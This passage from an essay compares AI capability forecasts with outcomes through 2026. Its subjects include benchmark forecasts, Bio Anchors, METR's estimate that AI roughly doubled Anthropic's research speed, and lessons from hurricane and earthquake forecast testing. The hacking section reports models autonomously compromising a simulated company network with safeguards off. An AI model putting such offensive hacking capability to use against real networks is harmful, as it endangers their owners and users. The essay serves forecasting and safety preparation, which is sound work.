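Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would match the experts on RE-Bench. Their central estimate was December 2026, about a year too late. Their 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the right date, but an interval of nearly eight years is easy to get right.

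### What 421 people expected of 2025

The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's review of a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close for RE-Bench (forecast 1.1, actual 1.13) and for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (40%, against 40.7%). They were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60%, against 72.6%), and too high for SWE-Bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%).

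The survey respondents' largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. Epoch AI read the explanations some respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On the two benchmarks where both the survey respondents and Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best available score, their forecasts were almost the same, so the backtested method had no clear advantage over the median forecast of a few hundred interested people.

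The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for hacking would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for autonomy would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. If the three were independent, the median forecasts gave that outcome a probability of 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.30, or 11.7%. That is very slightly worse than the 12.5% from answering 50% to every question, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

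Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. Respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but a respondent who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

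About half the respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and the rest expected this later. The two groups did about equally well on the 2025 questions, so a year of benchmark scores hardly changes the odds between short and long timelines. One reason is that many people with long timelines also expect scores to rise, but doubt that high scores mean AI can do the work.

### Forecasts of 2026

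On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the central estimate to 24 hours and gave a 60% chance that the longest horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours.

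In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon had grown from five hours to 12 in two and a half months, which means doubling every two months. By early March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

This was a change of mind and doesn't count as a failed forecast, since 12 hours is well below 24. METR's tasks also gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so for a while nobody could have confirmed that 24 hours was too low. When models become too capable for a test to measure, forecasts of their scores on it may become impossible to check.

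Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts and his own against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and they earned those records with live forecasts, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

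In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most other forecasters on both tests. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most people expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. His forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

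Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Growth sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, which continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. On the S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues used, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor every month, so scores rise slowly at first and quickly through the middle.

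Whether FrontierMath scores jumped in 2026 depends on which of two defensible starting points is used for 2025. The rise from 40.7% to 94% multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 23 in nine months. The earlier rise to 40.7%, from the best score of 2% when the survey opened, multiplied the odds by 34 in about a year. Measured from 2%, progress in 2026 was only slightly faster than in 2025. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. From there, the odds only doubled in 2025, which makes 2026 look like a dramatic jump.

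Hardly anyone foresaw AI's progress in mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had good information about benchmark scores but expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

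### Bio Anchors, six years on

In 2020, Cotra published a much longer-range forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. It used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. It then estimated how fast developers' "effective compute" (computation adjusted for how efficiently they could use it) was growing. By these estimates, developers would have enough effective compute to train human-level AI in the 2050s.

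Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's model got a lot right. Computation drove progress, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, and the strange-looking comparisons with biology held up well. The large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the real rate was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, the model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

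A rough calculation shows how much that changes the forecast. Suppose the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI is a factor of 10^12. At 3.6-fold growth a year, covering that distance would take 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it would take fewer than 12. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar change in a fuller calculation. A 2023 version of the model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, gave a median of 2043, but with the corrected growth rates it gives 2030.

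Cotra based the faulty number mainly on a study of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, and the six points fit the curve well. That implies progress of about 68% a year, but Cotra used a lower rate because she thought narrow benchmarks would overstate progress on harder goals. Later research found that progress was instead up to ten times faster on hard tasks, where more improvements were still available. More data from the same image-recognition task would have made the fit more convincing without correcting the error.

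Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked with Pimpale on the 2025 forecasts, criticized Bio Anchors as overconfident because it entered such numbers as single values instead of ranges. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

### Who came closest?

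The median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted 2025 benchmark scores very well. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also thinks that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. He worked out that rule after seeing the results, and it allows a very wide range of dates.

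In the AI Digest survey of 421 forecasters, Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks highly in forecasting contests, came 14th. If everyone had been guessing, a person chosen in advance would have had a 0.7% chance of finishing in the top three. But Epoch AI named these two after it knew the ranking, so it is more relevant how often any two well-known forecasters would do this well by luck. If 20 of the 421 were well known, there would be about a 14% chance that two or more of them finished in the top 14 by luck. The two results are therefore mild evidence of skill, and Wildeford's earlier record adds to it.

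Cotra's other forecasts show that accuracy on one question can carry over poorly to another. Cotra's 2020 forecast now looks decades too slow. Cotra later came third in forecasting 2025, but within two months of making a forecast for 2026, considered it much too low.

The forecasts are also closely related. If AI progresses faster than expected for 18 months, people who expect fast progress will do well on forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all at once. Dozens of correct forecasts may then reflect one correct opinion about speed. AI 2027 deserves credit for stating that opinion early and in detail. But anyone who always predicts fast progress would also have looked accurate over a period of fast progress, and it will take a slowdown to distinguish their forecasts from those in AI 2027.

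### Hacking ability

Cybench scores had already risen faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

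An analyst who had extended the trend before the release would therefore have expected this level of ability in about November. How bad that miss was depends on how much uncertainty the analyst had stated. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. A seven-month miss is small compared with that three-year interval, but it matters much more to a company that had planned to have its defenses ready by the central date.

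A second case was harder to forecast from a trend. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favored the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start.

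Before these models, a curve fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on this network would have been flat at zero, matching the past perfectly and predicting failure. The switch from never to always succeeding may exaggerate the change in underlying ability, as all-or-nothing scoring of a long chain of steps often does. A record of how far each earlier model got would have helped a forecaster more.

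A forecaster could also have looked at results on easier networks. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April. But one success on an easier network doesn't show how long the harder one will take. To estimate that, the forecaster would need to know how much harder it is for AI models and have several earlier pairs of networks to compare.

### AI that speeds up AI research

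Some of the most consequential forecasts concern AI's ability to speed up AI research. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, with far more access than outsiders usually get. The team used internal data and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

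Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Given this spread, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

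METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers. How much weight readers should give the report therefore depends partly on how much they trust METR's judgment. METR says that Anthropic didn't pay it, though the company provided free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of the METR team disagreed about some of the findings.

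The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A forecast that Anthropic would cross this threshold by August might be scored right or wrong depending on which report the judge had read.

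METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had played a part in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the cause may instead be reinforcement learning that trains models to reason before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models show a similar change a year later, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same method.

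The two explanations predict nearly the same scores up to October 2026, so the public curve is weak evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ after that, because a new training method would raise the rate of progress once, while AI that improves AI research could keep raising it. METR may already have evidence that distinguishes the two, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

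If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute also contributes to progress and AI isn't making it grow faster, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Those improvements depend about equally on researchers' work and on computation for experiments. In a standard economic model, output is then proportional to the square root of each, so the work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research had judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees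 4x more productive*.

### A forecast that missed and was rebuilt

METR's finding can be used to test a dated forecast from the AI Futures Project's timelines model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's figures to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model with the most aggressive assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, the result would favor the rival by a factor of at least five, although this would somewhat overstate the evidence because the 1.7 figure is uncertain.

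Others had also expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz says the result didn't surprise him, but he wrote this four days after the report, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

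Lifland and colleagues responded by making their dates much earlier. In August, the member whose dates were earliest gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

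They supported the new dates with several calculations. Anthropic's staff have reported how much AI speeds up their work, and extrapolating the growth in those figures gives mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. They also kept only the runs of their old model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026, which give a median of February 2027. Requiring those runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the dates later. These calculations share much of their evidence, including reports from a single company, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the new dates than it seems.

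Discarding the runs that didn't match is a sensible way to use new information, but it is also retrofitting. The remaining runs match November 2026 because the forecasters selected them for that match, so it is no evidence that they are right about 2027. The model's original miss still counts against it. The new dates can still be tested, though, and should be easier to judge than the Bio Anchors forecast because they are so close.

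### Why feedback would undermine the old backtests

Most backtests of AI progress cover years when people did nearly all the research. These backtests can show that progress was steady while people did the work. If AI takes over much of the research, the speed of progress will depend on how capable AI already is, and data from those years contain almost no examples of that happening.

An invented example shows how little warning a forecasting record might give of a sudden acceleration. Suppose human researchers alone would raise an index of AI ability by 10 points a year. AI speeds them up by 1% at first, and this speedup doubles with every 5 points on the index. The index then rises by 10.2 points in the first year and 11.0 in the second. After two years, an analyst who had forecast 10 points a year would have a nearly perfect record, and ordinary measurement error could easily hide the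 difference. In the third year the index rises by 16 points. About four months into the fourth, it goes to infinity, because the formula leaves out everything that could slow research down.

Real research has such limits, and the dispute is about when they will slow progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research work, more work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computation to test their ideas. A doubling of progress shows that a shortage of computation hasn't stopped them so far, but it may later. He therefore treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep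 accelerating.

METR found no bottleneck already holding Anthropic back. But Chan and Huamani also quote its view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. So there is no track record for the second half of the feedback, in which AI does that work by itself.

People may also change the process on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down, and the 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues applies only if there is no substantial slowdown. If companies slow down, the dates could pass without anyone learning whether the forecast was right.

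## How much weight should a clean backtest get, and what would earn it more?

Backtests of past AI progress are an easy way to reject bad forecasting methods, even though they may be a poor guide to a period in which AI does the research. Suppose a rule about capability jumps gets two questions right and three wrong. The probability of that sequence is 0.9² × 0.1³ for a rule that is right 90% of the time and 0.5^5 for a coin-flipper, which makes it 39 times as likely for the coin-flipper. A reader who initially gave the rule a 10% chance of being skilled should lower that to 0.3%. Searching through many rules or adjusting them afterwards can only improve a method's backtest score, so a method that scores badly even with that help is probably no good.

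A good score deserves real weight when the cases are many and independent, the model has few adjustable parts, and a mechanism tested in other ways explains the fit. Weather forecasting meets these conditions better than most fields. Physics-based models calculate air motion from well-tested equations, and every storm provides new outcomes within days. According to NOAA's *National Hurricane Center saw improved forecast accuracy during 2024 Atlantic hurricane season*, the US weather agency's hurricane model improved forecasts of storms' tracks by 8% and of their intensity by 10% in a three-year test. The model then beat its predecessor in live forecasts of the 2024 season.

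A model with many adjustable parts can also earn weight if it has enough data. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) describes a neural network trained on global weather records and nearly 5,000 storms, and backtested on the storms of 2023 and 2024. Its five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to a storm's true position than those of the leading European ensemble, which combines many runs of a physics-based model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how the network can be so accurate with such coarse data.

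The US National Hurricane Center then scored the network's live forecasts for 2025. The table shows some of the average position errors from Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), *Forecast Verification Report*, converted to kilometers.

| | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 |
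| European physics-based model | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 |
| Hurricane Center's official forecast | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 |
| Naive forecast | 544 | 794 | 428 | 748 |

The backtest correctly indicated that the network was very good, but it overstated the network's lead at five days, which was 90 km in the Pacific and only about 3 km in the Atlantic. The comparison is inexact because the table uses a single run of the European model, not the ensemble. The five-day averages also come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them made six hours apart for the same storm. In 2026 the network's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones through early September, and a method that combines several models did better than both, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

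The Hurricane Center's naive forecast uses a storm's current motion and the typical behavior of past storms, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. Comparing the official forecasts with it helps show whether large errors come from a bad forecaster or a hard year. In 2025 the official three-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' intensity had errors 45% larger than their five-year average, while the naive forecast's errors were 65% larger than theirs. The official forecasts therefore improved relative to the naive ones, from errors 43% smaller to errors 50% smaller. People forecasting AI capabilities could use "the old trend continues" as their naive forecast in the same way.

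### Checking a claim about 2027

Suppose a company announces, "Our curve fits the dates of the last five capability jumps, so AI will cross threshold X in 2027." A reader can check this claim in five steps.

1. Count the independent cases. If the jumps were on five benchmarks but came from two generations of models, they are closer to two cases than to five. With the accuracies assumed for the rule about jumps, two successes have a Bayes factor of 3.2, and five have one of 19.
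2. Count the models tried. Ask which other curves, starting years and benchmarks the analyst looked at, including any dropped after a glance.
3. Check what the analyst fixed in advance. The definition of a jump, the allowed error in its date and the meaning of threshold X all matter as much as the curve. A dated document is much better evidence than the analyst's memory.
4. Compare the curve with a naive forecast. If jumps have come about once a year and a date counts as correct when it is within three months, a date picked at random has an even chance of being correct. "A year after the last one" may do much better. Also ask how often the curve predicted a jump that never came, because the company mentions only jumps that happened.
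5. Ask whether X lies outside the tested range. If all five jumps took place at lower levels of ability, they can't distinguish this curve from one that dates them equally well and then levels off.

The answers determine how far the curve should move the reader's forecast. Suppose the curve implies an 80% chance that AI will cross X by the end of 2027, and the reader's other evidence implies 20%. A reader with 19% confidence in the curve should forecast 0.19 × 80% + 0.81 × 20%, or about 31%. If X is outside the tested range, and the reader thinks a curve that predicts well inside the range has only a 50% chance of predicting well at X, confidence in the curve falls to 9.5% and the forecast to about 26%.

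### Three forecasts recorded in advance

The 19% is the most that a reader with a 10% initial belief should have after an analyst tried 20 rules about capability jumps and found one that got five questions right. Suppose the analyst now publishes that one rule, with its answers to the next three questions, and all three answers turn out to be correct. The Bayes factor is

(0.9 / 0.5)^3 = 1.8^3 ≈ 5.8.

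Three live successes are therefore stronger evidence than the five selected backtest successes, whose Bayes factor was at most 2.1. The live successes multiply the odds by 5.8, which raises the probability from 19% to about 58%. The reader's forecast for threshold X then rises from 31% to 55%, or from 26% to 37% if X is outside the tested range.

The 58% is generous because it starts from 19%, which was an upper limit. If we start from the stricter estimate of 9%, three live successes raise it only to 37%. One miss out of three would lower the 19% to 13%. Easy questions make live forecasts weaker evidence, just as they do with backtests. If anyone who followed the news would have been right 80% of the time, three successes raise the 19% only to 25%. The analyst must also have published just one rule, because recording forecasts from all 20 and later advertising the best would bring back the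 selection problem.

### How seismologists freeze their models

Seismologists have built a system for collecting live forecasts from rival models. In California, the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) group asked research teams to submit forecasts by January 1, 2006, for the following five years. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011) describe the rules in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts*. The organizers divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each about 10 km across, and each cell into 41 magnitude ranges. Every team had to give the number of earthquakes it expected in each range of each cell. The organizers had also specified the data source, how to process the data and which tests they would use. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) notes that testing on future earthquakes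 effectively removes concerns about overfitting.

The organizers chose earthquakes of about magnitude 5 and above because they could expect at least 20 in five years. At magnitude 6 they could expect only about two, far too few for a test. They could still learn something about large earthquakes from smaller ones, thanks to the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log N = a − bM,

where N is the number of earthquakes above magnitude M, a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1 almost everywhere. Each step up in magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer.

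The test period produced 31 earthquakes, but 17 of them were the magnitude-7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010 or events that could be associated with it, so the effective sample size was much smaller. In the cells where earthquakes occurred, the best forecasts had given probabilities about ten times higher than a random forecast would have. The teams' ranking depended on the scoring method. One team most often gave the highest probability to the cells that were hit, while Helmstetter and colleagues had the best average probability and the best likelihood score. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013) judged the Helmstetter model the best in the official evaluation of 17 forecasts, *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*. The model assumes that earthquakes will tend to strike where small ones have been frequent since 1981.

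Later work gives a rare direct comparison between a backtest and live forecasts. Researchers combined Helmstetter's model with others and fitted the combinations to the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010. Five of the 16 combinations did significantly better than Helmstetter's model alone, even after a version of the Akaike criterion was used to penalize each extra parameter. One improved the logarithmic score by more than 0.5 per earthquake. Over the 22 earthquakes in southern California, that amounts to a Bayes factor of e^11, or about 60,000, assuming the earthquakes are independent.

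Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, then tested all 16 combinations on the 40 earthquakes of 2011 to 2020. None was significantly better than Helmstetter's model. Bayona and colleagues think the combinations relied on relationships that changed over time. A penalty for adjustable numbers can't detect that. Forty earthquakes, many of them also in clusters, are too few to prove that the combinations add nothing, but enough to show that nobody should have believed the 60,000.

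RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which runs such tests around the world. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report CSEP's largest result for California in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. From 2007 to 2018, 27 models running automatically on CSEP's computers produced 51,625 forecasts, each for the following day. The models took in each day's new earthquakes, but most kept the same settings throughout. In that time, 597 earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or above occurred.

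Of the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of this size, 20 were consistent with the total number, 15 with the locations and 20 with the magnitudes. The result for the total number depends on allowing for the way earthquakes cluster, and only two models passed a stricter test that treats them as independent. The experiment also exposed a probable programming error that readers could not have found from the documentation alone. One of the other six models, which forecast only larger earthquakes, forecast a rate more than 4,000 times the one in its documentation.

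All the models then running underestimated the number of earthquakes on the days when four major sequences began. In three of the four, more than 80% of the models were consistent with the daily counts over the next two weeks. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the models took a couple of days to catch up. A model can therefore have an excellent eleven-year record and still give no useful warning of the day a major sequence begins. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict when an AI capability jump will happen.

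Seismologists still use backtests. CSEP began a similar experiment in Italy in August 2009, with 18 forecasts covering five or ten years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) checked the submitted forecasts against past earthquakes while the live test was starting. This helped the researchers find problems in how they had specified the forecasts and tests, years before the live results could have revealed them.

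### What an AI version would need

In an AI version of CSEP, rival teams would submit working code, and an independent organization would run it on every new model. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose future they predict. The organizers would also have to fix the targets in more detail than seismologists do, because a benchmark score depends on much more than the AI model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* says that a dated forecast should specify the benchmark version, the tools the model may use, the grading method and the computation allowed per answer.

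Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years. The earthquake magnitude scale doesn't have this problem, but a five-year test like RELM would outlast most AI benchmarks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* proposes, as one remedy, repeatedly running a fixed panel of openly available models. Testing the panel on each new benchmark and the one it replaces would help connect their scales.

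AI forecasters could also follow RELM in choosing events common enough to test, such as modest departures from a trend. They would soon learn which methods forecast these well. But AI has no established counterpart to the Gutenberg–Richter law for estimating how often large jumps occur from the number of small ones. Without one, success on small jumps would be only weak evidence about large ones.

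Several existing efforts resemble parts of this design. The AI Digest survey recorded its forecasts in advance, and so does the forecasting website Metaculus, with written rules for deciding what happened. Both can show which people forecast well, but a person's method may change from year to year, and nobody else can run it. Pimpale and colleagues came closer to a RELM entry by publishing a specific method, its past errors and dated forecasts, but they were one team forecasting three benchmarks, with no rivals bound by the same rules. Sarma and colleagues suggest funding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which could supply those rivals.

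### Why doubt is not a reason to wait

Someone who gives a backtest little weight may decide that there is no need to prepare until the evidence improves. This is a mistake if being unprepared costs much more than preparing too soon. Suppose a company wants its defenses ready before AI gains a dangerous ability. Each month that the defenses are ready too early costs 1 unit, and each month that they are late costs r units. Let F be the chance that the ability arrives before the planned date. Moving the date one month later saves 1 unit with probability 1 − F and costs r units with probability F. The best date is where these balance:

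r × F = 1 − F, so F = 1 / (1 + r).

If being late is ten times as bad as being early, F is 1/11, so the company should be ready by the date that has a 9% chance of being too late.

Suppose a forecast of the arrival date is a bell curve with a median of 24 months from now and a standard deviation of 6 months. The cumulative chance of arrival reaches 9% at 1.34 standard deviations before the median, which is month 16. If the company then learns that the forecast rests on a selected backtest, and doubles the standard deviation to 12 months while keeping the same median, the preparation date moves from month 16 to month 8. Greater doubt about the forecast makes preparation more urgent because it makes an early arrival more likely.

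Discounting a curve can also move the median, if the company's other evidence points to a later date. If the median moves from 24 months to 48 and the standard deviation rises from 6 months to 24, the preparation date is still month 16, as it was under the original, confident forecast. To justify waiting, the company needs evidence that an early arrival is unlikely, and a weak backtest doesn't provide any.

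The main objection is that acting early also has drawbacks. Defenses built too soon may protect against the wrong threat, and restrictions on a useful product harm the people who would have benefited from it. The best date to act depends on how serious these drawbacks are.

| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Standard deviation of 6 months | Standard deviation of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
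| One third | Month 28 | Month 32 |
| Equal | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 3 times | Month 20 | Month 16 |
| 10 times | Month 16 | Month 8 |
| 30 times | Month 13 | Month 2 |
| 100 times | Month 10 | Four months ago |

When being early and being late do equal harm, uncertainty doesn't change the date. When being early does more harm, greater uncertainty is a reason to wait longer. The bottom row also shows that someone could easily use this calculation to justify immediate action by asserting a large enough ratio between the two harms. The ratio therefore needs as much scrutiny as the forecast, and it rarely has a track record.

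Sarma and colleagues suggest timing each measure by the evidence most relevant to it, so a company or government doesn't have to choose one date for everything. Changes to workforce policy, for instance, can respond to observed job losses, while safety and security measures should follow changes in AI's abilities. They also recommend deciding in advance which observations would force a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Cheap preparations can then start at once, and expensive ones can wait for one of these observations if that leaves enough time. If a defense takes six months to build and has to be ready by month 8, work on it must begin by month 2, even if none of them has occurred.
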